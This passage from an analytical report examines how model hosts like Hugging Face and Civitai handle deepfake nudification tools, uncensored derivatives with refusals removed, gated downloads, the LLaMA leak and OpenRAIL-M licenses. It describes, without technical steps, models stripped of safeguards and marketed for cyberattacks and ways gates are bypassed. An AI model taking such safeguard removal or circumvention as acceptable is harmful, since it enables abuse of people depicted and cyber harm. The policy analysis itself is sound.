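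On 5 August, AI Forensics announced on its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those able to produce such images. Testing an app is easier than screening every request to it, so the prototype doesn't disprove the company's claim. But Hugging Face would not need to screen every request if it could find the offending Spaces and suspend them until their makers added filters. Lead researcher Paul Bouchaud explains in IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* that only the developer of a Space can currently add safeguards, and that most don't.

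Better moderation of Spaces, like switching off GPT-4chan's demo, would leave the weights available. It could still prevent a lot of abuse if many of the people who submitted these requests can't or won't run a model themselves.

Some weights on the site are just as clearly against its rules. In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Each tool was a small file that adapts an image model to one person's likeness, and the filenames showed that the files were meant for a model used mainly to make pornography.

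Even judged leniently, by their stated purpose alone, the tools violate Hugging Face's policy, which forbids sexual content created without explicit consent. The company did not respond to Transformer's request for comment before publication. Since the rule is clear, such files probably stay up because nobody checks uploads closely enough or because removing them is a low priority.

### Uncensored derivatives

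In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. That was about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models on the site. The count depends on uploaders tagging their own work, so it misses any uncensored derivative they left untagged.

In early October Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same person still had several other models on the site. One was another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, available to anyone who accepted its conditions, and its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face does not seem to have judged models strictly by how their makers advertised them, because it also left up other uploaders' models, including one described as built for offensive cybersecurity.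 That model's creators said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

The people who make these derivatives argue that removing a model's refusals doesn't give it a criminal purpose. The developer of one tool for doing so regards the refusals as censorship and told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face's policy is consistent with this view, since it forbids content designed for attacks but doesn't explicitly ban models that answer everything. GitHub's critics made the related argument in 2021 that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the scientific basis for removing refusals, feels "a bit torn" about whether such models belong on the platform.

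Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished product to everyone. That difference matters for casual users, though deleting all 6,500 would only delay a capable group.

The defenders' argument is strongest for general-purpose models and weakest for models whose makers advertise them for attacks. Removing only the latter would be a modest step that the existing policy clearly permits, but it would also lead uploaders to describe their models less openly.

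### What moves a host to act

Hugging Face removed some tools for making deepfake pornography of female celebrities after Transformer and 404 Media reported in 2025 that it hosted hundreds of them. A year later, most of the users Transformer had identified still had accounts, though some or all of their uploads were gone. Many similar tools were still available. Reporters can check only a sample of uploads, so a host that acts mainly on their reports will leave most of the other tools online.

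User complaints can also prompt moderation. Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a help page, explains that reporting a model or Space opens a public discussion. This suits a licensing dispute better than a complaint from a woman who has found a model of her own body. Staff also receive private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owners of one Space that the company had flagged it after a private report about images in its gallery, and that they could have it reinstated once they removed the images or added guardrails. Hugging Face can evidently demand safeguards from a particular developer, even if it can't filter the whole platform.

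Businesses that a host depends on can influence what it forbids. Civitai banned AI models that depict real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors.

Governments have mostly regulated the images rather than the tools that make them. Sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in the United States and Britain, and creating them is illegal in Britain and some US states. According to Transformer, neither country had an explicit ban on distributing the tools in force as of June 2026, though Britain had passed one and not yet implemented it. Gorwa and Veale point out that it is difficult to decide when a model that could produce an illegal image should count as equivalent to the image.

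The European Union went further on 16 June 2026, when the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to create intimate images of people without their consent, and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, subject to formal adoption by the Council, which represents the member states. The safeguards rule matters most for general image editors, because their makers could no longer rely on an innocent description of the tool. But the ban targets the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them. Stan reports the objection that the tools need not be apps and are already available upstream, on Hugging Face. Many of the makers there are individuals whom a regulator would struggle to find, so the host is the obvious place to apply pressure.

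Existing European law provides only some of that pressure. The heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably too small. Smaller platforms must still enforce their own terms proportionately, which could become awkward for a company that hosts tools it forbids. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that after the AI Forensics findings, Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom, and to Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content.

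A change of owner could alter Hugging Face's incentives. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the site will remain open to models from every developer and lists safety among the things Nvidia could help improve. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported in October that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The deal has not closed. Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still gave that date in November.

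Nvidia has far more to lose from lawsuits and regulatory action than Hugging Face does, so its ownership might make moderation stricter. But Nvidia also sells the chips that run these models, and both companies signed a letter in July urging the US government not to unduly restrict open-weight models. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site. If the sale goes through, Hugging Face's staff will have to decide what to do about uncensored derivatives of Nvidia's models, and they can expect the same suspicion GitHub faced when it removed code that exploited a product of its owner, Microsoft.

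## Where removed models go

When a host deletes a model, anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it again to another account, another host or a file-sharing network. This is called displacement. The effect of removal depends on how many people then obtain the model, compared with how many would have if the host had left it up. A surviving copy therefore proves little by itself, though people who think removal is pointless usually cite displacement.

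Four kinds of evidence help show whether removal works: how many removed models turn up elsewhere, how soon they do, how much effort it takes to find them, and what happens to downloads across all hosts. Downloads are the most informative but the hardest to measure, because hosts count them differently and nobody records copies shared privately. Removal would be futile if most models reappeared within days, an ordinary search found them and total downloads stayed level, but it would have some use if most never came back or came back where few people could find them.

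### DeepNude and Stable Diffusion 1.5

DeepNude, a June 2019 app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, was an early AI tool that stayed in circulation after its removal. Its anonymous maker withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. But customers still had the program, and copies soon appeared on GitHub. Some still seemed to be online when Gorwa and Veale looked in 2023. It is unknown how many people used the copies.

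In October 2022 Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, calling them a leak of its intellectual property. The model grew out of research at the company Runway and the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI supplied the computing. Stability AI had been holding version 1.5 back when Runway published it on Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not know what the two companies had agreed, so it marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Runway had helped create the model and was free to share it. Stability AI soon withdrew the request.

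Daniel Jeffries, then Stability AI's chief information officer, explained that the company had delayed version 1.5 because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal uses. Two companies held the same weights and disagreed about publishing them, and the more willing one published them, a small instance of the unilateralist's curse. Hugging Face could not correct this because the dispute brought to it concerned ownership, which it could not judge, rather than safety.

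Runway deleted its Hugging Face page in 2024, and re-uploads soon ranked among the site's most downloaded recent models. Displacement can be strong for a popular model, but nobody was trying to suppress these copies. They kept the familiar name and Hugging Face's free bandwidth, and anyone whose software relied on the old page only had to change an address.

### How Civitai came to ban real people

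Civitai is a better test because it removed a whole class of models that many people wanted and others wanted gone. The site opened in 2022 and by November 2024 had about 3 million registered users and 12–13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Its users mostly share adapters, small files that adjust a larger image model to produce a particular style, object or person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) collected data on 221,304 adapters and found that 33,804, about 15%, were tagged as imitations of a real person. Allowing for duplicates and uncertain cases, it identified 8,243 individuals.

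Civitai had always forbidden sexual images of real people, but the rule applied only on its site. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users downloaded one adapter for a person and another for a sexual act, then combined them on their own computers. Users could also offer money for models that did not exist yet. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 such requests from before February 2025 and confirmed that 323 sought the likeness of a real person.

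Payment companies ended all this within weeks, though journalists had been reporting on it since 2023. Under pressure from its card processor, Civitai first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes were not enough, and on 20 May 2025 Civitai announced that the processor had stopped serving the site.

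Two days later Civitai banned all depictions of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) covers both famous and private people, however innocent the picture. Fan art of Indiana Jones must be removed if it looks like Harrison Ford. The company cited new American and European laws, but it also wrote that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished within the week. Because the ban covers satire and tributes as well as abuse, Civitai avoids the questions about purpose and consent that Hugging Face struggles with.

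Some users had started organizing an archive through the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first mentioned the pressure. By 27 May the group had more than 100 members. Civitai had promised the original uploaders a short period of access before deletion, but many models became unavailable sooner than the archivists expected, and one archivist complained of being unable to back up "many thousands" of them. A host that announces a ban well ahead gives people time to copy the files, so Civitai's haste probably limited how many models moved elsewhere.

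### Counting the copies

In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Its reporter had obtained a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic listing at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted. It gave each model's name, old address and hash, a string of characters that identifies a file's exact contents. The reporter looked these up on a website the archivists had built, which led to the copies.

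On these figures, about one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face after two months. More copies must have survived, because the method could find only files that the archivists had listed. People may also have saved the most popular models first, so the surviving models could account for more than a tenth of the use. Still, if removed models automatically moved elsewhere, the share should have been far larger, since the archivists had a head start and a program for uploading models in batches.

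Uploaders gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model" to protect them from moderators. A search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would therefore not bring them up, and a user had to know about the archive's website to find them.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week later. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company then removed only some of the models whose addresses Transformer sent it. It left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open, although just a few of them seemed to have moved much of the material. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, invited people to report violations but did not say whether staff were looking for such models.

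In *Monet*, a later and much larger survey, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts for image models whose descriptions advertise a use that the hosts forbid or restrict, such as explicit sexual content, deepfakes or copyright infringement. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. Of these, 8,318 were on CivArchive, a site that indexes models from elsewhere, publishes no content policy and relies mainly on Hugging Face to store its files. Of the models on CivArchive, 997 were still available after Civitai had removed them.

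Wang and colleagues' abstract describes those 997 models as 12% of all the harmful models, but they are 12% of CivArchive's harmful models and only about 4% of the total. Neither percentage is a survival rate, which would require the total number of models Civitai had removed, including those that vanished. The count does show that removed models can remain accessible for a long time.

They also interpret the dates as evidence of a mass migration. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and a huge number of its models appeared on CivArchive the next day. But the archive itself could equally have imported them in bulk, and Civitai's own intake of such models hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. It seems likely that someone copied the catalog while most uploaders stayed on Civitai.

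Much of the copying is unrelated to removal. SeaArt, another host, took 749 of its 806 harmful models from Civitai to fill out its own collection. About 9% of all the models in the survey had descriptions that linked to copies on other hosts. A model that already has copies elsewhere remains available when one host removes it.

Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's mirrored files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard to notice for a host that depends on user reports. The researchers propose that hosts share the hashes of models they remove, so that each can look for exact copies without relying on descriptions. An uploader could defeat this by altering the file slightly, but it would still catch unaltered copies already on the site. The 424 accounts are also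 few enough for people to review by hand.

### Whether fewer people used them

No study appears to have measured whether total use of these models fell after the ban. Ghosh and colleagues' data end in January 2025, four months before the ban. In Wang and colleagues' data, CivArchive's listings average 23,023 downloads, about 15 times Civitai's average. But they took the download counts from the listings, and the counts may well include downloads that the original site recorded before any removal.

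*Beyond the Peak* (2025), by a Civitai user, offers the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It puts the number of images published on the site at 6.15 million in March 2025 and 5.50 million in June, a fall of 11%. This is weak evidence, because the counts cover every kind of image but leave out those made privately or on other sites, and the fall followed several policy changes at once. *Beyond the Peak* also reports that creators were moving their models to other hosts, which would lower Civitai's figures without reducing use.

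The ban appears to have hurt some users and creators. On a Telegram channel for making sexual images of people without their consent, Maiberg found users complaining that the models were already gone, and one prolific creator wrote that the removal "really" affected them. But Maiberg expected the setback to be short, because the original creators could upload their models to other sites.

Openly advertised models of real people seem to have become rare. Wang and colleagues found only 935 across all eight hosts in data running to May 2026, whereas Wagner and Cetinic had found 33,804 on Civitai alone 16 months earlier. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Wagner and Cetinic used Civitai's internal tag, while Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and kept only models that advertised the purpose. A keyword search would miss a file called "Test model", but so would a casual user,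 so part of the difference probably reflects a real loss of visibility.

Archived adapters also become outdated, because each one works only with the image model it was made for or its close relatives. Hawkins and colleagues saw the number of deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face jump in August 2024, when a better image model called Flux came out. People who want likenesses for the next such model will need new adapters, which an archive of old files won't contain. The ban also closed Civitai's market for commissioning these adapters, but creators can rebuild that market elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe one operation, mostly devoted to pornography and copyrighted characters, that took orders through an online form and displayed 914 completed commissions.

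### Hosts abroad and torrents

A host under another government may keep models that an American host removes. China has the most developed alternatives, partly because people there have been unable to reach Hugging Face without a virtual private network since at least September 2023. L-Squared suggests in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that the site was probably blocked because it gave access to models that did not comply with China's new rules on generative AI. At the time, Alibaba's ModelScope had just over 1,000 models, compared with more than 200,000 on Hugging Face, but it claimed 2 million developers and 45 million downloads. In March 2026, *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (Madduri, 2026) described ModelScope and Hugging Face as the two largest model hosts in the world.

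Foreign hosts can be strict too. Wang and colleagues found 1,708 of their harmful image models on the Chinese host LiblibAI, but only 20 on ModelScope, which is also Chinese. A model made to show Xi Jinping singing would probably fare badly on either. Moving abroad therefore helps a releaser whose model breaks the home government's rules but not the foreign government's. Some model makers use the strictness of Chinese hosts to deter copying. Four of them pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into their models' descriptions, which helps them trace unauthorized copies and may also cause strictly moderated sites to delete those copies.

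Torrents need no host, so no company can delete a file shared this way. But the file remains available only while somebody with a complete copy keeps sharing, or "seeding", it. A model that many people want can spread this way, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, but most models don't attract that much interest.

Interest in torrents rose in September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face and some users feared for its independence. Few people seem to have followed through. In the discussion started by NitrAI's *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face*, one developer promoted a torrent registry that was still in early development ("pre-alpha") and was looking for people to seed its models. Another participant said that their own trained weights existed nowhere else because there was too much data to host at reasonable cost. According to an automated news summary, Daily News'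 *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, a second registry takes its files from Hugging Face. If so, once a model was deleted there, its torrent would depend on people who had already downloaded it.

An older project for sharing Llama models by torrent, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, started in September 2023. By June 2026 it had 60 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, and had not been updated for over a year. Stars measure interest, not downloads, and none of these projects seems to have published download figures. For comparison, Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026).

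### Futility and friction

Removal is futile against determined users, who will usually find a copy of any model that was popular enough for others to keep.

The opposing claim is that most people are not so determined. A removed model loses its place in search results, ratings, sample images, one-click use and free bandwidth, and each loss turns some people away. Download figures make this plausible. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models on its site account for 49.6% of downloads, while half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Simply being online brings a model very few users. But popular models may also be better, so the figures don't measure how much of their success comes from being easy to find.

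Better evidence exists for other kinds of website. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied court orders that made British internet providers block pirate sites. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites and did not use legal ones more. When they blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, people used legal services more. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both lost active users and attracted fewer newcomers, although members of one became more hostile.

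These results apply only partly to models. Film viewers and forum members have to keep returning, and they may give up at any visit. Someone who wants a model needs to download it only once and can then run it on their own machine indefinitely. Many pirates could also switch to a cheap legal service, but sexual images of a person who has not agreed to them have no legal substitute. Removing models therefore probably has a smaller effect, though it should still be greatest among newcomers, who don't yet have the files or know where to ask.

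Other businesses can also eliminate the inconvenience that a removal creates. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful models in their study available through two companies that run models for customers over the internet, so users have nothing to download or install. Substitutes matter at least as much, and a ban on likeness models doesn't restrict them. A person who can't find an adapter for a particular woman may no longer need one, since most of the popular image editors that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face in 2026 would undress a woman from a single photograph.

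The aftermath of Civitai's ban fits the British finding that blocking many sites works but blocking only one does not. Many Civitai users moved their models to Tensor.Art, so for a few weeks the ban mainly redirected them. In July 2025, Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure from payment processors, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that creators were running out of easy places to go. Payment companies could restrict models more widely than any single host could, because several hosts depended on them. But their reach has limits. Tensor.Art described its restrictions as temporary, and Wang and colleagues still counted 781 harmful models there in data running to May 2026. Hugging Face, which stored the archivists' copies, did not follow with a ban of its own.

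## Gated downloads

Gating in principle allows a developer to share a model with some people and withhold it from others. It takes effect at the download, whereas a host that removes a model acts after people have had a chance to copy it. Oakden-Rayner wanted similar controls for GPT-4chan. Meta tried gating its first LLaMA models in 2023, but the restriction failed after about a week.

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

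A model uploaded to Hugging Face has no gate unless somebody adds one. Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a help page, explains that the uploader opens the model's settings and clicks a button to enable access requests. After that, a user gets the files in four steps:

1. The user logs in to a Hugging Face account and opens the model's page in a browser.
2. They agree to share their username and email address with the uploader, who can add other questions, such as employer, country or intended use, and boxes to tick.
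3. Under automatic approval, the default, they get access as soon as they submit the form. Under manual approval, they wait for the uploader to accept or reject the request.
4. They download the files in the browser, or with a program that sends a token identifying their account.

Each user needs their own approval, even if a colleague already has one. The uploader can download a list of everyone who applied, with names, email addresses and application times, and can withdraw anyone's access without notice, even under automatic approval. A rejected user cannot apply again unless the uploader resets the request. Losing access does not affect files the user has already downloaded.

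An organization with a paid plan can also put several models behind one gate. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a single approval then covers every model in the group, including any added later. The organization may therefore approve people for models it has not yet built or tested.

The uploader makes all these choices and can leave a model ungated by keeping the default settings. Hugging Face can impose a gate, as it briefly did on GPT-4chan, but it rarely seems to get involved. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone replied to a frustrated applicant that the company "does not intervene in principle" in approvals. A gate also doesn't show that the uploader is cautious, since even an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 had one.

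### Screening, recording and assent

An uploader may gate a model to choose who gets it, to know who took it, or to make users agree to a license. The same form can serve all three purposes, but usually serves some much better than others.

Choosing who gets the model requires manual approval and some way of checking what applicants write. Stanford's Shah Lab says in the forum thread *Gated Models* that it asks people who want its medical models for proof of valid ethics training. This is close to the system Oakden-Rayner had in mind for medical data. Meta also reviews applications for its Llama models, and the review can take a few days according to *Hugging Face*, a page of its developer documentation.

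Much of Meta's screening may not be aimed at misuse. Someone replying on Hugging Face's forum told a refused Llama applicant that Meta rejects people who live in the European Union. Hugging Face lets uploaders block visitors with European internet addresses from a gated model if its license prohibits distribution there, but anyone with a virtual private network can get past the block. Meta also refused a robotics researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology access to SAM 3, its model for picking out objects in images, according to the applicant's appeal (hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*). The institute has been under US export restrictions since 2020, which may be the reason. Rules based on where people live or work would not stop a careful misuser with an acceptable address and employer.

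Screening also turns away people with ordinary projects. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an applicant who wanted the model for making 3D digital content said that Hugging Face would not let them submit a corrected form after a rejection. The applicant may have left something out, but Meta also had only the form to judge from.

Keeping a record of who downloads a model is easier than screening them, because it works even when approval is automatic. The uploader can use the record to warn users about a flaw or see which universities and companies are interested. The record is a weak way to catch wrongdoers, since opening an account takes little more than an email address, and it doesn't show who received the files from an approved user.

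Developers can use a gate to make users accept a license, as the BigCode project did with StarCoder, a model for writing computer code. BigCode, led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the model in May 2023 under an OpenRAIL license, a type of use-restriction license that requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the restrictions. Before downloading StarCoder, users had to tick a box accepting the license and promising to comply with its use restrictions. BigCode thus got evidence that users had seen the terms, without having to judge whether they were trustworthy. That evidence may help if the license ever comes before a court. Gates are used this way often enough that Hugging Face's documentation includes ready-made wording for an "Acknowledge license" button.

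### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to control who received its first LLaMA models. On 24 February 2023 it began taking applications for access to the language models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta said it would decide case by case and admit academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The license allowed only noncommercial research, a limit that Meta said would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

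On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that several torrents were soon available. One person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model. Futurism's *Loose Lips* inferred that the leaker was most likely someone to whom Meta had given access.

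Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility with openness. It also said it would not give up open research, according to Fortune (2023).

Meta then tried to get the copies taken down. On Hugging Face, a staff member (osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*) announced that Meta had asked for the removal of an app built on LLaMA, and invited both sides to comment publicly. Delangue warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March an agent for Meta wrote to GitHub about llama-dl, a program for downloading the models. *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) named only one repository but stated that most or all of that repository's copies infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. GitHub therefore applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

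That is a large number for a single letter, but the repositories were copies of a downloading tool, and the torrents did not depend on GitHub. Meta also did not clear the weights from ordinary hosts. In June 2026, more than three years after the leak, Hugging Face, the largest host, still had a working copy of the smallest original model on its *llama-7b* page, which belongs to an account called huggyllama. The page carries a notice that visitors should use the files only if they already have Meta's approval. Hugging Face counted 189,033 downloads in the preceding month. The number of people must be much lower because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a lot of software downloads old models automatically and repeatedly.

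Meta's gate delayed public access by a week. The takedown requests made some copies harder to find and caused trouble for the people who had posted them, but came too late to do more.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They considered the LLaMA leak predictable and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They also accused the company of doing little to stop the model from answering dangerous requests. Meta may have relied on the gate instead of such safeguards, in which case the leak removed the model's only protection.

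Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the general public in July 2023 and allowed most commercial use, but it kept an application form. Before downloading the model from Hugging Face, users had to accept Meta's license and acceptable-use policy on a Meta website, using the same email address on both sites. Meta was no longer trying to limit the weights to researchers, so the form served mainly to get users' agreement to the terms and record who had agreed.

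### A thousand recipients

An approved recipient, like the developer, can decide whether to publish the model. After the LLaMA leak, some people argued that wider access would make AI safer, and a recipient who believed this could have posted the torrent thinking it was right. Gating can therefore reduce the number of people who get a model in the first week but still recreate the unilateralist's curse among them.

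If a developer approves 1,000 people and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. The same calculation applies to 1,000 people who each have a 0.1% chance of making an uncensored derivative. For the chance of a leak to fall to 5%, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

Even 0.1% may be optimistic if anyone can apply, because a person who intends to leak the model has a strong reason to apply. The model can leak if reviewers miss just one such applicant.

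The developer can approve fewer people. With 100 recipients of the same reliability, the chance of a leak falls to 9.5%, and with 20 it falls to 2%. But approving fewer people also reduces the research that justified sharing the model. Each additional recipient also adds less risk than the one before. The first adds 0.1 percentage points, while the 1,001st adds less than 0.04, because by then the model has probably already leaked. The more people a developer has approved, the less reason it has to be strict about the next one.

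A developer could make recipients more careful by altering the weights very slightly for each person, as a kind of serial number that would identify the source of a leak. If the fear of exposure made recipients ten times less likely to leak, the risk for 1,000 people would also fall to 9.5%. Hugging Face's gate gives everyone the same files, so after a leak the uploader has a list of suspects but can't tell which of them did it. Even with serial numbers, two recipients can compare their copies to find the differences, and further training may blur them. Casper and colleagues include tracing models and their descendants among the unsolved technical problems of open-weight safety. The threat of exposure would also do little to deter someone who had applied under a false name.

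The most reliable remedy is to let people use the model on the developer's server without giving them the weights. Users then have no weights to leak, and the developer keeps controls that it would lose by handing them over. Such access can include fine-tuning as well as asking questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an intermediate level of access at which users fine-tune a model through a programming interface, and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

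This would have suited some of LLaMA's intended users but not all. Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that researchers can do work with a full model that they can't easily do with a closed one. The developer must also pay for the servers and secure them against theft, and a determined user can still train an imitation on the model's answers. But only the few employees who can reach the files could leak the original, rather than everyone on the approved list.

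### How common gates are

Longpre and colleagues examined the most popular models on Hugging Face and found that gated ones accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, through August. Models that only required users to accept conditions made up 2.4%, and those that also required personal information made up 1.2%. They describe gating as on the rise, which is true compared with earlier years taken together, because almost no downloads came from gated models before 2023. But the share for models that only required acceptance was down from 3.3% in 2024. These figures probably understate how many uploaders use gates, because they are weighted by downloads and a gate sends some users elsewhere.

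Gates tend to accompany restrictive licenses. The technical paper *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (October 2026) lists the terms of the nine language models used in its experiments. It marks two Llama models and Cohere's noncommercial model Aya Expanse as gated, but none of the three models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. These markings may be incomplete, because they leave out Google's Gemma models, which a forum reply in *Cannot download models* lists as gated along with Llama and the image generator FLUX.

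Several of the most important open-weight developers have released models without gates. DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all appeared in 2025 under permissive licenses, and anyone could download them without applying. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many leading 2026 releases are gated. A gate would do little to control access to many of them anyway. For example, the six headline releases in Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of the site in June and July, include the coding model Ornith-1.0, which has an MIT license. Its developer could use a gate to record the first people who downloaded it, but the license would let any of them post an ungated copy.

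Llama's license also allows redistribution, under conditions, and ungated copies of Llama are easy to find. On Hugging Face's own forum, a user who had waited a long time for Meta's approval was advised to try the ungated versions from unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software (*Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*). The refused applicant who was told about the European Union received the same suggestion on that forum, with the remark that the content was "basically the same". In its model card for *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, as a third-party catalog reproduces it, Mirage-Studio offers "the exact same model" specifically to people whom Meta has turned down.

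Some uploaders do keep the gate. One Llama 2 derivative kept Meta's form, headed *Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face*, including its instruction to get Meta's permission first. Meta can also act against uploaders when it chooses to. The Heretic project makes a tool for removing models' refusals. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post, reports that the project took down all its Llama derivatives after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. The plain copies from unsloth are at least as easy to find as Heretic's derivatives were, and forum users openly recommend them, so Meta has probably decided to tolerate them.

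## Use-restriction licenses and whom they bind

The license that users accept before downloading a gated model is meant to bind them afterward, along with anyone who later gets the model from someone else. Whether it does depends on what the license requires and whether a court would enforce it against a particular person.

### What OpenRAIL-M requires

OpenRAIL-M is a ready-made license that any developer can attach to a model. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, "open" means that recipients can use and share the model for free, and M stands for model. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, adapted OpenRAIL-M from the license of its language model BLOOM.

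Clauses 2 and 3 grant rights about as broad as those in an ordinary open source license. Every recipient gets a perpetual, worldwide, irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model, and a license to any patents needed to use it.

Clause 5 then forbids 13 kinds of use, listed in an attachment. Some, such as exploiting minors, are already illegal almost everywhere. Other restrictions go further than many countries' laws. Users may not publish machine-generated content without labeling it, impersonate people without their consent, or leave a decision that damages someone's legal rights entirely to the model. They may not use the model for medical advice, even if a hospital has tested it carefully. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, advises users who have fixed the problem behind a restriction to ask the licensor for a separate license.

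The OpenRAIL license's list of forbidden uses does not mention removing a model's refusals, and clause 5 lists fine-tuning as a permitted use. Someone can therefore apparently make and publish an uncensored derivative of an OpenRAIL model without breaking the license, as long as they include the list with it.

Clause 4 requires anyone who redistributes the model or a derivative to include the restrictions in their own agreement with recipients "as an enforceable provision", tell recipients about them and give them a copy of the license. Redistributors can choose the other terms themselves. Under the license, offering the model through a website counts as distribution, and a new model trained to imitate the original's outputs counts as a derivative.

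The Open RAIL-M license is vague about enforcement. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, notes that redistributors must make the restrictions enforceable but need not enforce them, and that the license doesn't specify who could. Clause 5 adds that redistributors must "require" their own users to comply. Mitchell, a lawyer, could argue either way about whether that means threatening to sue violators.

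No clause ends the license when a user breaks the rules. The only termination clause ends the patent license of a user who brings a patent suit over the model. A licensor could still argue that the whole grant is "subject to" the license's terms, so a forbidden use was never licensed, but the text does not require a violator to delete the model. Clause 7 reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", which the licensor can realistically do when the model runs on its own server but can hardly do once someone has a copy on their own computer.

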